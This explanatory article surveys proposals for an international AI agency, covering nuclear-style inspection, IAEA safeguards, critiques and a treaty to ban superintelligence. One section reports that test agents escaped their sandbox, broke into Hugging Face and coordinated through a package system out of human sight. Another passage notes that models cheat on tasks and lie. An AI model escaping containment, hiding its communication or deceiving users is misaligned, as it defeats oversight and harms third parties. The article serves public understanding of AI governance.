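# Proposals for an International AI Agency and the Campaigns to Create One

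## What an international AI agency is, and what exists today

An international AI agency is a proposed organization through which states would jointly oversee, restrict or study the most powerful artificial intelligence. It would be a standing body with its own mandate, staff and budget. Many proposals are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. No body with comparable powers exists for AI. Since 2023 scientists, company heads and governments have called for an agency, but they differ widely on what it should be. Some want inspectors or an outright ban, while others would accept a body that certifies countries or a panel that writes reports.

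Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models qualify changes fast. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Some proposals concern superintelligence, meaning future AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

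A rule on AI has to specify which systems it covers. One measure is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which regulators can count in arithmetic operations or in chips. Large training runs need large data centers, so outsiders have some chance of noticing them. But as algorithms improve, a fixed compute limit lets through steadily more capable models. The alternative is a capability threshold, a defined level of AI ability that triggers a rule or a meeting of states. Companies already set such thresholds for themselves. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out its upcoming Astra model reaching "Critical," a threshold in the company's safety framework, because of the model's skill at cyberattacks.

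### How states found an agency

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, uses a broad definition of "organization" that includes formal organizations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, small secretariats that serve a single treaty, and informal groups of governments such as the G7. What a body can do depends largely on how states create it, which is usually by treaty, UN resolution or summit declaration.

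A treaty, often called a statute when it creates an agency, gives the firmest legal footing. Governments negotiate and sign a text, each ratifies it under its own constitution, and it takes effect once an agreed number have done so. It binds only the states that ratify it, but it can impose extensive duties on them, including a duty to admit inspectors. Treaties are slow, though, and an agency may gain its powers long after it opens. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and adopted a safeguards document, the basis for its declarations, measurements and inspections, in 1961. It took the lead against the spread of nuclear weapons with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and gained stronger powers of verification (the checks by which one party confirms that another keeps an agreement) only with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Maas and Villalobos doubt that there will be forty years to do this for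 AI. A treaty can also create almost no agency. The Biological Weapons Convention has a small support unit and no inspectors, because its members never agreed on verification.

The UN General Assembly can create a body by vote, without ratification by any parliament. The new body can convene, study and report, but the resolution does not oblige states to obey it. The UN's present AI bodies began this way. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces them from the Global Digital Compact, which all 193 member states adopted in 2024, to a founding resolution in August 2025 and a first large meeting in July 2026. That is quick for diplomacy, but strengthening the bodies will take longer. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the only scheduled review comes in 2027 or 2028, although any state may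 table a new resolution sooner. The Security Council, unlike the Assembly, can order states to act, and one early proposal for an AI enforcement agency relied on that power. However, five states, including the United States and China, hold a veto there.

A summit declaration is the fastest way to create an international body, though it has no legal force of its own. Heads of government announce the body and their officials start work. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force this way in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force publishes standards, which about 200 jurisdictions now apply, and lists the countries that fall short, which banks then avoid. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* article, sees little hope at present that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace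 of AI, and proposes a new standards body instead. He estimates that states could build it within months by a summit declaration, according to a Bulgarian summary of the article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*. The weak point of this approach is membership. A group of like-minded governments decides quickly, but Ho and colleagues warn that it may find other countries harder to enlist later.

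### What such a body could do

Ho and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, listed eight jobs for international institutions. Four concern science and technology: safety research, building expert consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They then sorted the jobs into four idealized organizations.

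A Commission on Frontier AI would do for AI roughly what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate, gathering experts from many countries and reporting what they agree on. It would have less research to draw on, because work on the risks of advanced AI was thin compared with the 14,000 papers behind the IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite. An AI Safety Project would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and would have its own compute and access to leading models. Companies may refuse that access because a visiting researcher could copy a model, and the project might pull safety researchers away from the developers building the systems. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI for countries that lack it, somewhat as Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, does with vaccines, at the risk of spreading technology that people can also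 use to cause harm.

The remaining model, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, comes closest to what most people mean by an agency. It would set standards, help states adopt them and perhaps check that they comply. States might simply report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The International Civil Aviation Organization goes further and examines whether each country's rules and regulators meet the standard. An AI body could go further still, and find and inspect large data centers somewhat as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as monitoring gets more intrusive. Yet they rated only two of the eight jobs, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, as definitely helping against rivalry between states. In 2023 they could name no international body that monitored compliance. Control of inputs consisted of American,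 Japanese and Dutch export restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment.

Maas and Villalobos cut the field more finely, into seven models, and collected the objections to each.

| Model | What it does | Precedent | Nearest body in Ho and colleagues | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Gives states a shared body of knowledge, without recommending policy | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI | Almost two decades of joint assessments preceded the IPCC |
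| Political consensus and norms | Brings governments toward common, often non-binding, positions | OECD, G7, G20 | None | Wide membership can mean slow and minimal agreement |
| Coordination of policy | Aligns national rules; may certify industries or countries | Civil aviation, Financial Action Task Force | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards may lag behind the technology |
| Enforcement | Uses bans, licenses, inspections and export controls | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors | AI may not resemble nuclear material closely enough |
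| Emergency response | Warns of incidents and coordinates the reaction | Financial Stability Board | None | Acts after a dangerous system is already in use |
| Joint research | Pools money and talent | CERN | AI Safety Project | Models may leak |
| Sharing benefits | Gives poorer states access | Gavi, IAEA fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative | May spread dangerous technology |

The main positions of 2026 favor different models. Supporters of nuclear-style inspection and supporters of a ban on superintelligence both want enforcement, but they disagree about whether the body should monitor the dangerous work or forbid it. People who favor certifying countries want coordination. Those who favor science and an open forum want to start with the two consensus models.

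Maas and Villalobos set out options for opponents of a new agency alongside their seven models. A government with a large market can regulate at home and let its rules spread abroad, lawyers can apply existing international law to AI, and states can widen the remit of existing bodies. Maas and Villalobos are cautious about new institutions because states now tend to extend old arrangements and the United States has moved toward non-binding agreements. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise predicted several overlapping institutions rather than a single one.

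### Where the idea came from

Academic proposals go back at least to 2013, when one author suggested an Emerging Technologies Treaty that would have covered AI. In 2018, France and Canada planned a panel modeled on the IPCC, and that plan became the looser Global Partnership on AI. The idea reached a wide public in April 2023 with *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, an essay in *The Economist* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Anka Reuel, then a doctoral researcher at Stanford. They warned of cybercrime, election misinformation and newly designed toxins, and called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI with support from governments, large technology companies and nonprofits (quoted in The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*).

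On May 16, 2023, Marcus repeated the suggestion to a US Senate subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin asked how any authority could regulate AI from outside the United States. Marcus replied that the diplomacy was "over my pay grade," but argued that the companies would benefit, since training a separate model for each of some 190 countries would make no sense for them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, then broke in to "echo support" for the idea. He named the IAEA as a precedent and said the United States had leverage, through the chip supply chain and its power over the companies, to set standards that other countries would need to join. In *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) recalls that Altman had told him of his support just before the session, and that he never expected Altman to tell the senators.

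Marcus and Altman wanted different kinds of agency. The one Marcus and Reuel proposed would convene experts and develop tools, and Maas and Villalobos classify it under political consensus. Altman wanted a US or global agency that could grant and revoke licenses for the most powerful AI systems, O'Brien reported in *Watch live OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*. Later that spring, Altman and his OpenAI cofounders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon supported the proposal.

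Marcus was pleased but feared regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules to shut out smaller rivals. By July 2023 he had concluded that treaties would take years, and *Jumpstarting AI Governance* announced a philanthropically funded center that would give ready-made regulatory tools to countries without their own experts.

### Why the subject returned in 2026

An incident in July 2026 made the risk Altman had described three years earlier easier to picture. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the company had lowered the models' guardrails and told them to pursue "advanced exploitation." The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions without a person directing each one. They exploited a flaw in another company's software to escape their isolated test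 environment and reach the internet. Then they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for secret information that would help them in the test.

*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives details from OpenAI's technical report. The agents used an internal software-package system as a message board to exchange technical information with no human involved. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed the activity on July 19. It stressed that the test conditions did not resemble its normal products, which limits what the episode proves about AI in ordinary use. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of its Claude model had compromised three organizations during tests,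 after a configuration error gave the models internet access.

On September 9, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned after three years training new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and suggested a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

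Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for slower progress at the frontier whenever safety work cannot keep up. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, but Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that he now judged the situation "totally different" because current systems give far more evidence of their abilities and failures. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk endorsed the call within an hour, Altman by 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind by evening. Hassabis had already proposed an industry-wide standards body in July.

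Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Any longer pause would need the agreement of other states. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for government. If they did not, he wrote, the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, which Marcus had worried about in 2023.

### What exists in December 2026

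The calls led to many meetings. On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron convened governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, around a common text. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, but the French communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. On November 24, the UN secretary-general asked states to establish AI safety safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The General Assembly holds an informal session on responsible AI on December 15.

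The standing international bodies are these:

- The UN has a scientific panel that reports on the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which next meets in May 2027.
- The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched an AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. Its more than 40 founding members include figures from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.
- China leads a World AI Cooperation Organization for sharing technology and experience, whose founding agreement 38 states have signed, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.
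- Older forums such as the OECD and the G7 discuss AI policy, and the standards organizations ISO and IEC write technical standards.

None of them can enter a data center, demand a model for testing or order a company to stop. Nighat Dad, who served on the UN panel, told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies and the governments of the countries where they are based can slow the technology down. Those governments sometimes intervene. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

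## The case for an inspection agency like the nuclear one

People who want inspectors for AI usually cite the IAEA, which sent foreign officials into sensitive nuclear plants throughout the Cold War. They argue that if rival states could accept inspections for nuclear energy, they could accept them for frontier AI.

### Where the nuclear agency came from

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly on December 8, 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The American monopoly on the bomb had ended four years earlier with the first Soviet test, and other countries were learning the science. Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international body for use in farming, medicine and power generation. He hoped that splitting the atom might help unify a divided world (Afina and Lewis, 2023, *The nuclear governance model won't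 work for AI*).

Governments took three years to agree on the details. A conference at UN headquarters approved the agency's statute in October 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957. Under the statute, a country that receives help with civilian nuclear technology must let inspectors check that it does not use the help for military purposes. India complained during the negotiations that the burden would fall on poorer countries, while states that already had the bomb would escape it.

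Eisenhower's pool of uranium never amounted to much, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers, but the agency's inspections lasted. In the 1960s the United States and other suppliers began asking the agency to check the reactors they had sold abroad. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly every country without nuclear weapons now accepts inspection of all its nuclear material.

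### How safeguards work

Nuclear inspectors are meant to notice quickly if a state moves material from civilian to military use, in the hope that the risk of discovery will deter it. They do not guard the plants and cannot stop anyone from removing material.

The state first declares how much nuclear material it has, of what kind and where, and supplies the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors use the designs to work out where material enters and leaves and where they can measure it. The state must also keep national accounts of the material and report every later change.

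The agency then audits the material much as an accountant audits cash. It divides each plant into areas and does the same sum for each:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

If an area starts the year with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, takes in 120 and sends out 100, its records should show 520. If the measured stock is 519, one kilogram is unaccounted for. That alone does not prove theft, since some material sticks to pipes and every instrument has a margin of error, so the agency checks whether the gap is too large for such causes to explain. At very large plants, even normal measurement error is a concern. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms.

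Seals and cameras help where the accounting of nuclear material is weak. Inspectors close containers and hatches with seals that show tampering, and cameras film places such as spent-fuel pools. If a seal is intact and the film shows no movement, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. On visits, they also count fuel assemblies, test items with radiation detectors and send samples to the agency's laboratories, then compare the results with the declaration.

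All of this depends on knowing how much missing material would matter. The agency calls that amount a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium the figure is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope. Some physicists argue that a skilled designer needs less. Still, the figures rest on physics, so new ideas do not make them out of date. Inspectors also use them to decide how precisely to measure and how often to visit. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further for a bomb, it allows a year.

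During the 1980s, nuclear inspectors visited the installations that Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued a bomb out of their sight. They learned the extent of the program only after the Gulf War of 1991. In response, member states negotiated the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it declares much more, including its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to see places outside the declared nuclear sites, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal microscopic particles of uranium.

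The protocol is voluntary, though, and governments still leave it out of agreements. According to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, a planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia does not include it. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, was still satisfied with the inspection terms. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Iraq evaded inspections that were also limited to declared sites.

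When inspectors find a breach, the director general takes it to the agency's board of 35 member states. The board can declare that a state has broken its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency can also withdraw its technical help, but only the Council can order sanctions that bind every country.

### What supporters want for AI

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) contains the best-known version of the idea. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, should come under an international authority. The authority could inspect and audit systems, test whether they met safety standards, restrict their deployment, and set the level of security around them. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable.

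The post's three writers expected companies to adopt parts of the agency's future rules voluntarily, and individual countries to impose them, before the agency itself existed. The agency would deal with threats to humanity's survival and leave each country to decide such matters as what a chatbot may say. Companies and open-source projects could build models below the threshold without licenses or audits. The post also suggested a yearly limit on how fast frontier capabilities grow, which the new organization could back. The writers did not want to stop superintelligence altogether, which they thought would take something like global surveillance and might fail even then.

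The early steps have partly happened. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had AI safety laws. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, lists the laws' common elements as published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents and independent audits. The federal government was also working out how to test the hacking abilities of the most capable models.

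Altman returned to the idea of an international body in February 2026, at a summit of governments and AI companies in New Delhi. He said the world may need "something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI" and that it would have to respond quickly as circumstances change, according to The Standard's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. The matter was urgent, he said, because early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported.

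In May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States, with China as a member, that could resemble the IAEA. One route he suggested, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), was to link the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, with other countries' AI safety institutes. White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

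Altman's next version appeared in the *Financial Times* at the start of July. He proposed a "US-led international forum" to set standards, analyze capabilities and risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules. This offer of access closely resembles the nuclear bargain, with AI in place of reactors. He named the IAEA as a model alongside aviation safety rules and international financial standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

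In 2023, OpenAI listed inspection first among the powers it proposed for an international agency, but its 2026 statements are about coordination, standards and expert analysis. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside the data centers where companies train their models.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, noticed another gap in Altman's article, which did not mention the UN. Both had served on the UN's advisory body on AI. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in which every country could have a voice. They argue that leading companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny, and that voluntary promises cannot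 replace public authority. They add that most governments lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI and will import rules that others wrote.

Despite its name, the proposed agency would have much lighter powers than the nuclear one and would not license every model. It would collect evidence and support common standards for testing models, reporting incidents and monitoring. It would also train regulators and give governments a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. A coalition of willing states could start it without waiting for a universal treaty, and it could build on the existing network of national AI institutes.

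In September 2026, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a Turkish diplomat, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. While chairing The Elders, a group of former leaders, Robinson had already compared the arrival of AI with the start of the nuclear age in 1945. Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which gives supporters of an AI agency a second model. Its inspectors can carry out a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of giving notice, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024). In one way chemicals are more like AI than uranium is, because private companies make and use them everywhere for ordinary purposes.

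Critics raise two independent objections to the nuclear model. Some think AI differs too much from nuclear material for the inspection method to carry over. Others think the method may well carry over, but that the IAEA's history shows how little inspectors can do when a state refuses to cooperate.

### Whether AI is enough like uranium

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, two security researchers writing for the London think tank Chatham House, raised the first objection within weeks of OpenAI's post. They point out that a nuclear weapon requires particular materials in particular forms, so whoever controls the materials controls the weapon. Inspectors can also detect even tiny traces of these materials. AI, by contrast, is software with uses in every part of life. Training it may take huge supercomputers, but companies design the resulting systems for mass use, and open-source release makes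 them even harder to contain. In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy likewise told Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

Nuclear safeguards rely on material accounting, which works because a kilogram removed from one place must turn up in another. Copying a trained AI model leaves the original in place, so the same kind of accounting would not detect the copy. AI also has no stable equivalent of the "significant quantity," the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a bomb, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute.

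The most common reply is that inspectors should watch the hardware. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, likes the idea of an "IAEA for AI" and thinks chips are easier to track than nuclear technology. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he notes that there are nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and only one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing them. An agency with access to that supply chain could learn where the biggest data centers are. Inspectors could then check for missing chips and smuggled models, and audit the AI systems there against safety standards.

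Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and several make this case. Baker (2023) argued that checking AI agreements might be no harder than the checks states have already managed for nuclear arms agreements, if inspectors focus on things like chips and researchers develop the methods in time. Sastry and colleagues (2024) also favored controlling hardware but conceded two weaknesses in the comparison with uranium. Chips are harder to find because they give off no radiation, and once a developer has released a trained model, anyone can run and adapt it, which has no close nuclear parallel.

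The hardware reply therefore supports an agency that inspects the largest training projects, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. It gives much less support to an agency that would have to control what people do with models already in circulation.

Afina and Lewis also questioned whether AI posed a danger comparable to nuclear war. Fear of nuclear war drove the founding of the IAEA, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do. In June 2023 Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and they worried that talk of extinction distracted from harms people were already suffering. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 has since weakened that judgment, because the fear of AI escaping control no longer rests on thought experiments alone. But the break-in did limited damage and did not bring governments together as the bombings of 1945 did.

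Critics also often raise the leading role of private companies in AI as a difference. The nuclear agency has some experience with private companies, since it inspects plants that private utilities run in countries such as Japan. But AI companies have more to hide from one another than power companies do. Hatz discusses a study by Ding of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI laboratories would be reluctant to share information with inspectors for the same reason.

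Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, defends the nuclear comparison but not an AI copy of the IAEA. She argues that nuclear history gives people a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence and stability, and lessons from arrangements that failed. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious statesmen once considered such proposals for nuclear technology. These uses of the comparison do not require AI to closely resemble uranium.

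Most of the works Hatz reviewed that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and many favor combining features of several institutions. Her review cites Chesterman's earlier work both as a proposal modeled on the IAEA and as a source for the warning that software is hard to control, which may help explain why the agency he now proposes has such modest powers. Because Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, her sample should lean toward people who find the comparison useful, so their doubts about copying the IAEA carry more weight.

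Afina and Lewis preferred something like the US Food and Drug Administration for the release of AI products, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments. They also supported an international agency, but thought it should be inspired by the IPCC. It would supply evidence, carry out long-term research, and assist negotiations and efforts to curb AI risks. States could create a new body or expand an existing one, such as the International Telecommunication Union, whose regularly revised mix of standards and regulations might suit a fast-changing technology.

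### Whether the nuclear agency itself works

Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq, and credit the agency with helping to reverse several countries' violations, though not North Korea's. Akash Wasil, then at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, is less sure. He accepts that inspectors provide valuable information, but points out that the IAEA can only investigate, judge the evidence and report. The response depends on governments, above all the most powerful ones.

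Iran is the usual example. In 2002 Iranian exiles revealed nuclear sites the government had kept secret. Inspectors investigated, the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council, and the Council imposed sanctions. The sanctions led to negotiations and, in 2015, to an agreement in which Iran cut back its program and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. According to Brundage, the deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, which would leave time to negotiate if Iran violated it. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, and the agreement gradually broke down.

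In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. In the days before, Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had said repeatedly that he could not be sure Iran's enrichment program was entirely peaceful, and Iran accused him of giving Israel an excuse, according to The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026). An AI inspectorate could be in the same position, because a state that wants to attack a rival's data centers could cite the inspectors' honest uncertainty as justification.

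The war also ended most of the inspections. As of June 13, 2025, the agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. In November 2026 inspectors still could not establish how much remained or where it was. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the attacks came first, and the agency still does not know the plant's exact location. Iran says its aims are peaceful, and the gap in the records does not prove that it diverted anything.

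Iran's case is weaker evidence against inspection as a technique than it may seem. Inspectors failed to detect the secret sites, which exiles exposed. But once inspectors had access, they could measure Iran's uranium stock closely enough to report how many weapons it might supply. Brundage notes that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings about Iran, but the country was bombed anyway.

Inspectors had less evidence in Syria. Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007. Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused them further access. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

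Wasil cites a separate Syrian case involving the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectors. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia supported Syria and tougher measures failed in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. The OPCW had not opened an official investigation of that charge when Wasil wrote.

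The IAEA model fits AI less well than it fits nuclear energy. The United States and China are home to the leading AI companies, and both have vetoes in the Security Council, so neither would have much to fear from being referred to it. The IAEA mostly checks countries that have no nuclear weapons and leaves the military programs of the recognized nuclear powers alone. Altman and others are right that Washington and Moscow cooperated on the agency while they built up their arsenals, but the inspections they backed fell mainly on other countries. An AI agency would have to start by inspecting the leading countries themselves.

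Brundage adds what he calls a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centers in the world, because each costs billions of dollars. The largest hundred would be much harder, and the largest thousand harder still. It might also be very hard to detect that a company had quietly switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. In Iran, inspectors could follow large-scale enrichment, but American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed about whether the government had decided to build a weapon. The 2015 deal was meant to give a year of warning, but Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours or even seconds. He hopes AI auditors might one day watch closely enough to keep up, but says nobody knows how feasible that is.

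Wasil answers his own doubts by arguing that an agency can be worth having without settling every dispute. Hardly any government wants AI to go rogue or to help someone make a biological weapon. If inspectors confirmed that everybody with very large amounts of compute followed a few basic rules, no one would have to abandon caution for fear that a rival already had. He adds that inspection need not work forever. In the plan he discusses, states confine the most dangerous research to one joint laboratory and use inspectors to detect unauthorized projects elsewhere. If that held, scientists might have ten or thirty years to learn how to build such systems safely.

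Both men would therefore tie an agency to an agreement that the strongest states wanted to keep. Brundage thinks the world could plausibly have avoided the Iran crisis if the 2015 deal had still been in force.

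## The case for a treaty banning superintelligence

Some campaigners want a stricter agreement, in which states ban superintelligence and any international body mainly enforces the ban. The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. ControlAI, a campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, proposes a looser coalition of states. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence nationally and commit the country to seeking a worldwide ban.

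### The argument

The case begins with the claim that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI report that contains the draft, explains that engineers do not write an AI's behavior line by line. Automated training sets hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why a model made a choice or how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers still fail at easier problems, such as stopping models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. People might not survive the first failure to control a superintelligence.

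Some people inside the companies share the worry. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed Jacob Coxon's warning and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI outperformed humans at everything.

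MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods, but the argument for a ban does not depend on that view. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, because regulators in fields such as nuclear power act on risks hundreds of times less likely. A risk of that size supports a long ban only if milder measures would not work. One milder plan is a short pause in which AI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, since early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust.

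Others doubt that superintelligence is coming. In November 2026, according to Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was no such risk and that the danger was the "technofascists" who control the software. The same month, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. That is not superintelligence, but it makes it harder to be confident that superintelligence isn't coming.

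Supporters of a ban argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country, including the one that built it, so no country would gain by finishing first. Miotti writes in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, unlike a nuclear weapon, which a person has to use. President Trump took the opposite view at the UN in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The two sides disagree mainly about whether a superintelligence could be controlled. Scher and colleagues concede that one that obeyed its owner could give that owner unrivaled economic and military power. A government that trusts its engineers to keep it obedient therefore has a reason to race.

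Restraint by one country would not remove the danger. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not stop others, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Supporters conclude that a ban must cover the whole world and that states must be able to check on one another. They disagree about whether this requires an agency.

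### What MIRI's draft contains

MIRI published the full draft of the treaty in November 2025 and condensed its fifteen articles in *Summary* (2026) the following May. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later.

Article I forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone under their jurisdiction work toward it. Members do not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to do so.

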